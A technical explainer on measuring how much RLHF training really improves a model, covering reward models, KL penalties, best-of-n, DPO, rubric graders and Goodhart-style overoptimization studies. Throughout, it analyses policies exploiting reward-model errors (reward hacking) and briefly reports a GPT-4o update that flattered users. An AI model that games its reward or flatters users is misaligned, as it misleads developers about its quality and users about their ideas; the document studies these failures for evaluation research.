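# Measuring the quality of an RLHF-trained model with a judge independent of its reward model

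## What RLHF optimizes and what a judge measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's GPT-3, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

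A developer who has trained a model with RLHF wants to know how much better it has become. The reward model's score is always available, but it usually goes up because the training optimizes it, so an increase doesn't show that the answers improved. To find out whether they did, the developer needs another evaluator, and which evaluators are suitable depends on how the training works.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

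Training begins with a pretrained model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors for this stage. We call the resulting model S, for starting model.

In the second stage, S generates several answers to each prompt and labelers rank them. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

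Developers then fit the reward model to the pairs. The usual assumption, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with the rest of the pipeline, is the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

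Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To obtain the scores, developers typically take S, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

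The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding five points to every answer to one prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both set the zero by convention, shifting the scores until human-written answers averaged 0. The difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is meaningful, at least as a prediction of which answer labelers would choose.

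Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human preferences by splitting their labelers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models picked the preferred answer 72% of the time for labelers in the training groups and 70% of the time for those in the group left out. Labelers agree with each other at a similar rate, so much of the shortfall may be human disagreement. Some of it is presumably error in the reward model, and the next stage trains the language model to maximize a reward that includes that error.

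### Training the policy

In the third stage the model in training, now called the policy, answers a fresh supply of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage with no human labels at all. The policy maximizes

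$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, S)$$

where x is a prompt and y the policy's answer to it. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of S, and the number β sets the price of moving. For a single answer the charge is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving it and S's. If the policy has become ten times as likely as S to give some answer, that answer must earn about 2.3β in extra reward to break even.

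Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the reward model's scores do to the policy. Rafailov and colleagues write it as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; S(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

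The optimal policy under this objective is the starting model S with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(score/β). Suppose S gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer about seven times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it gives that answer about 22,000 times as often. Real training only approaches this policy. The reweighting is the same whether the extra point came from better content or from a reward model error, so the score and true quality can diverge.

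### Other ways to optimize the same thing

Best-of-n needs no reinforcement learning. It draws n answers from S, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which compared several such methods on one small model, used n = 1,024 by default. The weights of S never change, but the reward model still selects the answers that reach the user.

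Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives the score of an answer as β log(π*(y|x)/S(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. DPO can therefore use the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores and train the policy directly on the labeled pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to S and lowering that of the rejected one. The log-ratio is still an implicit reward, fitted to the same kind of human choices and subject to the same kind of error.

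More recent work often replaces the learned reward model with a general language model that grades answers on request. In the simplest version, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used as a baseline, a model such as gpt-4o-mini gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10 and the mark is the reward. Their own method supplies a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. The grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

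$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with c equal to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it fails. Their rubrics held 7 to 20 items, with weights of 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses an optional one earns 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. A check against a known answer is the special case of a rubric with a single item.

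Several papers build on this. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, also covers their use beside answer checks in mathematics, where a rubric can penalize bad reasoning that still reaches the right answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives the grader tools, because graders that only read an answer can struggle to verify mechanical constraints even when the rubric names them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) takes the reward from an ensemble of graders and uses their disagreement as part of the training signal. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went furthest. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and now has the policy itself grade answers on rubric-guided data, with reinforcement learning improving the policy's grading and answering together.

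A training judge is a language model whose verdicts serve as the reward in this way. The proxy score is the score that the policy trains to raise, whether it comes from a reward model or a training judge. Rubrics make the target easier to read and correct, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is still a proxy, because the policy learns to pass the rubric as the grader used in training applies it.

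### Pairs, grades and win rates

Suppose a team has trained a policy P from a starting model S and set aside prompts that neither model saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues did this by drawing their test prompts from customers who were absent from the training data. Both models answer every prompt, and a person or an automated judge then has to compare the answers.

In pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The usual summary is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the evaluator prefers the policy's answer to a fixed comparison model's, counting each tie as half a win. A win rate of 50% means the two models are at parity. If the policy wins on 104 of 200 prompts, ties on 16 and loses on 80, its win rate is (104 + 8)/200, or 56%.

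P can be compared with S directly, or both can be compared with a third model. Dubois and colleagues used a third model, OpenAI's Davinci003. Their S was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and their P was the same model after PPO on human preferences. On 805 instructions, crowdworkers preferred P's answer to Davinci003's 55.1% of the time and S's answer 44.3% of the time. P is clearly ahead, but the two figures do not directly give the rate at which P would beat S. That rate would be about 61% if Bradley-Terry held for whole models as well as for single answers, but a head-to-head comparison avoids this extra assumption.

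In pointwise grading, the evaluator sees one answer at a time and scores it. Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 alongside their pairwise results. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries on a seven-point scale for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Their largest RLHF model earned the top overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves. Such scores give some information about how good an answer is. A win rate does not, because a policy that is better on every prompt wins 100% of the time whether it is slightly or vastly better. A reward model is also a pointwise grader, although it is trained on pairwise comparisons.

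### Who or what could score P

The easiest judge to obtain is the reward model that trained P, since its developers already have it and it can score any number of answers. But it isn't independent of P, even on unseen prompts. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes two failures that are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, so testing it on new prompts reveals the problem. A policy trained too hard against a flawed reward model still scores well on new prompts, because the reward model scores those answers with the same flaw.

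The same reward model can be a reasonable judge of some other system. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to choose among versions of the supervised model, none of which had been trained to maximize its scores. Whether a judge is suitable therefore depends on how it relates to the policy it evaluates.

A second reward model is more independent of the policy's training than the reward model the policy was optimized against. Lambert describes a design from Anthropic that splits the preference data in half, trains a reward model on each half, runs reinforcement learning against only the first, and scores the policy with both. The second model is still trained by the same recipe on labels from the same pool of labelers, and how much that matters is an empirical question.

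An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. It is cheaper than human annotation: Dubois and colleagues' simulated annotators cost about $12 per thousand comparisons, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. An LLM judge may or may not be independent of training. Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini both to reward their policies and to evaluate them, although they evaluated on a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a single grader and used a panel of three stronger models, each from a different family, only for evaluation.

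RLHF is meant to satisfy people, but the people who judge a model can also have helped train it. Most of the labelers who evaluated InstructGPT had also provided rankings used to train its reward model. To address this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group that had produced no training data. This group preferred the InstructGPT models to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers.

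Finally, some prompts have known answers, so responses can be graded by matching them to the answer rather than by anyone's taste. Gunjal and colleagues did this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Many requests can't be checked this way. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, only about 18% of requests were classification or question answering, while about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, which have no answer key.

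These evaluators can disagree about whether training improved a model. Dubois and colleagues trained a policy on the choices of simulated annotators, a pool of prompted language models with some random noise added. When the same pool judged the results without the noise, the policy's win rate against Davinci003 was 46.8%, compared with 36.7% for its starting model. When people judged them, the policy's win rate was 43% and the starting model's was 44%. A reader who sees only the simulated annotators' figures can't tell whether the answers improved or the policy only learned to satisfy the annotators it was trained on.

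## Why an evaluator that shares the reward model's errors overstates the gain

In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, the simulated annotators' ratings showed a gain that people's ratings didn't, presumably because training had moved the policy's answers toward whatever the simulated annotators overrated. Algebra shows how large this effect should be and which kinds of evaluator error produce it.

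### Splitting a score into quality and error

Each answer that the starting model S might give to a given prompt has a true quality V. The reward model scores the answer V + e, where e is the reward model's error on that answer. Another evaluator scores the same answer V + u, where u is that evaluator's error.

Training selects answers with a high V + e. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the top-scoring answers tend to be both. If V, e and u are jointly normal, selection raises the average of each one in proportion to its covariance with the score. Suppose training raises the average reward-model score by G. Then

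$$\text{true gain} = G\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,\,V+e)}{\mathrm{Var}(V+e)}$$

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + G\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,\,V+e)}{\mathrm{Var}(V+e)}$$

The last term is the overstatement, which depends on whether the evaluator's errors are correlated with the score that the policy was trained on. Even large errors leave the measured gain correct on average if they are unrelated to that score.

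Suppose quality V, reward-model error e and evaluator error u each have variance 1, V is independent of both errors, and the policy is best-of-16. The score V + e then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the chosen answer scores on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average. Half of the score's variance comes from quality, so the true gain is half of this, or 1.25. An evaluator whose errors are uncorrelated with e also measures a gain of 1.25 on average. If u and e have a correlation of 0.5, the shared error adds 2.50 × 0.5/2 = 0.62, and the evaluator measures a gain of 1.87, which is 50% more than the true gain.

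Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the same proportions. For normal variables, reweighting by exp(score/β) raises the average of any quantity by its covariance with the score, divided by β. The true gain is 1/β, but it is 2/β when measured with the reward model and 1.5/β when measured with the correlated evaluator.

The reward model in this example would pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's reward models matched the labelers' choices. Even at that accuracy, half of the reported gain can be error.

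The shortfall between the reported and the true gain is called regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the formula for a reward model equal to true reward plus independent noise. In this account, optimization increases quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that breeders have long used the same relation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will keep.

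*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. In the example, that means halving the gain measured by the reward model. But calculating the discount requires knowing the variance of the reward model's error, and estimating that variance requires a measurement of true quality from another source.

### Which evaluator errors matter

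A constant bias in the judge doesn't change the measured difference between the policy and S. If the judge scores every answer half a point too high, the extra half point cancels when S's scores are subtracted from the policy's.

A judge's bias toward some feature of the answers cancels out of the measured gain only if training doesn't change that feature. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points per 100 words beyond what the content merits. If the policy's answers are 150 words longer than S's, this bias adds 0.3 points to the measured gain. Length is a likely source of such bias, since Lambert calls it the most-rewarded surface feature and the easiest to over-optimize.

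The covariance in the formula is with V + e, so a judge can overstate the gain even if the reward model doesn't make the same mistake. If longer answers are somewhat better, training against a perfect reward model will also lengthen them, and a judge that exaggerates the value of length will overstate the gain. A judge that underrates whatever makes the new answers better will understate it.

Comparisons alone can't show how much shared errors inflate the gain. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that true quality and a judge's taste in presentation are perfectly confounded if comparisons are the only data. Any method that separates them relies on an outside assumption, and the "debiased" result is right only if that assumption is. Human labels can supply the missing information, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for judge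 error may not hold equally well for the two models being compared. This is a particular concern with RLHF because one of the two models was trained on a score that may correlate with the judge's errors.

Unlike errors shared with the reward model, random noise in the judge averages out of a mean score, so the measured gain becomes less precise but stays unbiased. Noise does push a winning policy's win rate toward 50%, because it reverses some verdicts and a policy that wins most of its comparisons has more wins than losses to reverse. The table extends the example to comparisons between the best-of-16 answer and a single random answer from S, with approximate win rates.

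| Evaluator | Mean gain | Win rate over S |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1.25 | 83% |
| Error uncorrelated with the reward model's | 1.25 | 74% |
| Error correlation of 0.5 | 1.87 | 85% |
| The reward model itself | 2.50 | 94% |

The evaluator with correlated errors comes within two points of the true win rate only because its noise happens to lower the figure about as much as the shared error raises it. A win rate can therefore look about right even when the judge is badly biased. If someone then averages repeated verdicts to reduce the noise, the bias shows up as an apparent improvement.

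Real judges are noisy enough for this to matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each judgment 50 times and found that verdicts flipped 14% of the time on average. It estimates that a single run over 100 questions will produce about 14 incorrect outcomes, and that a majority vote over 11 trials will reduce this to about 5. If these errors affect wins and losses at the same rate, a true win rate of 70% appears as 64% in a single run and 68% after the majority vote. Voting does not correct errors that the judge makes every time.

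### Fresh data or a different evaluator

New test data can fix one version of the problem. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, scored each rewrite on a small set of test items, and kept whichever scored best. After repeated rounds, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Part of each winner's score was luck with those particular items, which doesn't carry over to others. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

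New prompts don't remove a reward model's own errors. One possible response is to evaluate with a second model trained on separate data, as in the Anthropic design. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied the equivalent practice in management science, where researchers fit a predictive model to past data, use it to choose decisions, and use a model again to estimate how much those decisions helped. Of 55 published papers reporting such gains, 53 relied on model-based estimates.

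Splitting the data makes the two models' accidental errors independent, but not their systematic errors. Two models of the same form can be too simple in the same way, and regularization (the penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise) pulls both toward the same wrong answer where data are thin. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the false gain is arbitrarily large even though the models are accurate on held-out data, stable and trained on separate samples. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one, and a published method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%.

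The same argument should apply to reward models trained on two halves of one preference dataset. The split keeps the models from sharing errors caused by the particular labels in one half. Both models will still overrate whatever the labelers overrate and miss whatever the architecture fails to represent.

People can share errors with a reward model too. Lambert recounts that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model validated almost anything users told it. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Users who like flattery when they rate responses will probably like it in an A/B test as well. Expert testers had noticed that something felt off, but OpenAI shipped the update and withdrew it three days later.

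### Why quality can fall as well as stall

So far true quality has risen, but by less than reported. This must happen when the variables are normal and the error is independent, because the true share of the gain, Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(e)), shrinks as the error variance grows but never reaches zero. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, true reward would always increase with the proxy score. In their experiments it eventually fell, so something in this statistical model must be wrong.

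Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) later found both patterns in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the measure of true quality while best-of-n selected responses using the others as proxies. With one model as the measure, true reward hardly dropped, as the normal model predicts, but with another it declined under nearly all the proxies. Proxies of similar accuracy behaved differently, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which case applies.

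One possible explanation is the shape of the error distribution. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as power laws, produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed the case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As selection tightens, average quality first rises, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection.

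When errors follow a power law, an extreme score almost always comes from one enormous error. An answer of quality 0.9 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold than an answer of quality 0.1, but the two errors are about equally likely, so quality stops affecting which answers reach it. Under a normal distribution, the slightly smaller error is much more likely, so better answers are still more likely to reach the threshold.

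The decline can begin early. As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal can be used to select the top 49% but no narrower, and one with a correlation of 0.99 can be used to select the top 14%. Best-of-16 keeps roughly the top 6%, which is narrower than both limits.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the chance that S produces an answer scoring above t falls as 1/t³. Answers scoring above 1,000 then turn up once in a billion tries. A policy that produces them once in a thousand tries instead raises its average score by more than a point, with a KL divergence from S of about 0.013 nats (the unit when KL uses natural logarithms). The divergence for best-of-16 is about 1.84 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million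 once in a million tries gets the same gain with a divergence below 0.00003 nats. The average reward can therefore rise without limit while the policy remains almost identical to S, and if the extreme scores are errors, its answers are no better than S's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

They checked whether reward models have such heavy tails by using two open ones to score tens of thousands of sequences, some made of random tokens and some written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Still,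 heavy tails don't look like the main explanation for the observed declines. A bounded reward, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, rules out this particular failure.

Dependence between error and quality is the more likely cause, and Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion. If the two are independent among S's answers, the weight exp((V + e)/β) splits into a factor for V and a factor for e. Lowering β then shifts the policy toward higher V whatever the distribution of the errors, as long as the solution exists. The exact KL-penalized policy can get worse as the penalty weakens only if high scores go with low quality among the answers it currently gives.

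Correlation between quality and error can make true quality fall as the reward model's score rises, even when both are normally distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give quality variance a, error variance b, and the two a covariance of c. The share of the score gain that reflects true quality is then (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that quality varies more than error, which keeps this share positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true quality falls by a quarter of a point for every point the score rises.

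Errors can also depend on quality without being correlated with it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality V is standard normal. The reward model scores answers more than one point from the average exactly right, but its errors on the mediocre answers in between are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet answers scoring above 1 have an average true quality of 0.74, while those scoring above 3 average only 0.34, because most of the very high scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error's tail is thickest for the worst answers and selecting for higher scores lowers expected quality without limit.

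In RLHF, dependence probably arises because training moves the policy's answers away from those the reward model was trained on. *Embedded Agency*, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, calls this extremal Goodhart and compares it to extrapolating a trend beyond the data. Gao and colleagues expect that it caused most of the decline in their experiments, and they illustrate it with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping.

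Suppose that beyond 300 words, every further 100 words lowers true quality by 0.2 points, but the reward model overrates the longer answer by 0.5. The proxy score still rises by 0.3, so training continues to favor longer answers. A judge that overrates the longer answer by 0.3 will show an improvement of 0.1. If the judge overrates it by only 0.1, the result is a loss of 0.1. This judge still shares some of the reward model's bias toward length, so it understates the loss, but it correctly shows that quality fell.

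## What happened when trained policies were scored by someone else

Researchers have looked for this decline by training policies against a reward model to different degrees and having a second evaluator score the answers. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so their numbers are out of date. Their designs are still worth knowing, because *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) names one of them as its closest predecessor and newer runs that take their reward from an LLM judge face the same problem.

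### People judging over-optimized summaries

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written. The summaries improved under light optimization, but under heavier optimization the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

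The judges were the project's own labelers, whose choices the reward model had learned to predict. A difference in taste between the people who trained the model and the people who judged it is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. The reward model had stopped predicting the labelers' choices once the summaries differed enough from those it was trained on.

Tests of the finished reward models turned up errors that a policy could exploit. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of posters' own summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only about a quarter of the time. But the larger model gave a post's title pasted twice a higher score than the title alone in 42% of cases, compared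 with 15% for the smaller model. Supervised models presumably write few summaries like these, so such errors barely affect a reward model's measured accuracy, but training a policy against the reward model can make them common.

### A reward model in place of the people

Human comparisons cost too much to trace the whole curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a gold judge, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold judge.

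The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two simple curves fit it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Taking the square root makes d behave like a distance, because for small changes to the policy, KL grows with the square of the change. The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method and reward model.

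The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, which is too many to draw in practice.

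PPO has no such limit. Without a KL penalty, its divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curve can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but that score appeared to keep growing roughly in proportion to d. Someone watching only the proxy score would therefore see nothing unusual when the gold score peaked.

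Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined later and more gently. In the RL runs, the same α fit every proxy size. Reward models of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and more data helped beyond that. However, Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data quantity, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out. A larger policy didn't change much. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

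The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect was like ending the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Knowing that a policy stayed within 10 nats is therefore of little use for judging overoptimization unless one also knows the method.

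### What the synthetic gold judge leaves out

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy scored 10 answers, the top one was "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. Among 100 answers, the top one was a description of a tornado, which got 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which got 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. The gold model, which was the experiment's standard of quality, therefore rated the pothole definition the best of the three, though most people would disagree.

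Gao and colleagues list the gap between the gold labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. They also worry that reward models are too similar to one another. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and errors they shared would not lower the gold score. The gold labels also had no noise, whereas people often contradict each other and themselves. All of this probably makes the synthetic curves look better than curves from human raters would, although the experiment can't show by how much.

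*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates as a stand-in for the gold score and found overoptimization in DPO-type methods too, even though they have no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' RL curve fit the win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in d, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fit about as well, so these data don't favor the RL curve over the best-of-n curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with tighter KL budgets relied more on length.

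### Simulated annotators against people

The clearest contrast comes from Dubois and colleagues, who used human raters as well as models. Their simulated annotators rated the policy about 10 points higher after PPO, while human raters rated it a point lower. The win rates in the main results have errors of about 1.7 points each. If the errors here are similar, the simulated gain is much too large to be noise, but the human difference could easily be noise.

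One might suspect that the human raters were just too noisy to notice an improvement. The other policies they judged rule that out.

| Policy | Who labeled its training data | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Nobody (demonstrations only) | 44% |
| PPO | Simulated pool, with noise | 43% |
| PPO | A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Best-of-16 | People | 51% |
| PPO | People | 55% |

Raters saw an 11-point gain when the model was trained on labels from people, but no gain when the same algorithm and starting model were used with labels from the simulated pool.

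Dubois and colleagues had made that pool noisy on purpose. It consisted of 13 combinations of models and prompts, and during training they flipped a quarter of its verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency. They wanted a cheap setting for comparing training methods, and it worked well for this purpose. The ranking of methods in simulation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking in the human experiments. That correlation compares methods trained and judged in simulation with, for the most part, the same methods trained and judged using human feedback. It does not show that the simulated annotators measured any particular policy correctly, and for the PPO policy they were off by the entire gain.

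AlpacaFarm also plotted win rate against the reward model's score as optimization increased. People both labeled the training data and judged the results in the first panel, a pool of simulated annotators did both in the second, and a single GPT-4 prompt did both in the third. Win rates rose and then fell in the first two panels but did not fall in the third. With GPT-4, best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO. In the human experiments, PPO had the higher win rate, at 55.1% compared with 50.7% for best-of-1,024.

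Dubois and colleagues propose the low variation in GPT-4's labels as the explanation. A fresh verdict differed from the majority of three others at a rate of 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.10 for GPT-4. More consistent labels should produce a reward model that matches their source more closely, which leaves less error to exploit. When they tested parts of the simulated annotator setup separately, overoptimization was strongest with both the random flips and the 13 annotators, and it also seemed to appear with the flips alone. This supports their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis.

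The third panel also calls for caution because GPT-4 both labeled the data and judged the result, so any of GPT-4's own preferences that the reward model learned would count as quality. A policy can keep improving by that standard for a long time. The GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, almost the same as the 66% for a single human rater, yet the panel was still misleading about how far one can safely optimize. Agreement on ordinary pairs of answers is apparently not enough to make a judge reliable for measuring this.

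### The developer's own reward models as judges

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the split-data test that Lambert describes. Their reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To make the scores comparable, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of several thousand samples.

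The reward models trained on the two halves of the data gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, presumably because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model's half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually did poorly when scored by the 52-billion-parameter model.

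Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way, and they don't claim that the first 150,000 samples were safe.

Bai and colleagues also compared a reward model's predictions with people's choices. Crowdworkers chatted with two saved versions of the policy at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The policy improved during training, but by significantly less than the reward model had predicted.

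Not all of that gap was reward-model error. The predictions were based on single replies to conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers were steering live conversations. When Bai and colleagues had the reward model score the crowdworkers' conversations instead, much of the discrepancy disappeared. Replacing its scores with simple picks of the better reply made little further difference. When two evaluators see different prompts, their disagreement may come from the prompts, so measuring how much a reward model overstates a gain requires both evaluators to judge the same answers.

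As a remedy, Bai and colleagues also collected new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and retrained the reward model on them. In a controlled test, they trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from early models and another using the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and recent models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of why. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, covering a distance d in k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, adds βd log k to the gold score. At the distance where a single run would peak, four rounds would more than double the gain. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

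Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) contains both kinds of evaluation, for different purposes. To check whether safety training had made the model less helpful, Meta scored two checkpoints with its own safety and helpfulness reward models. The safety scores improved and the helpfulness scores held steady, so Meta concluded that helpfulness did not noticeably suffer. The steady scores are weak evidence for that conclusion if helpfulness fell in a way that the reward model can't detect.

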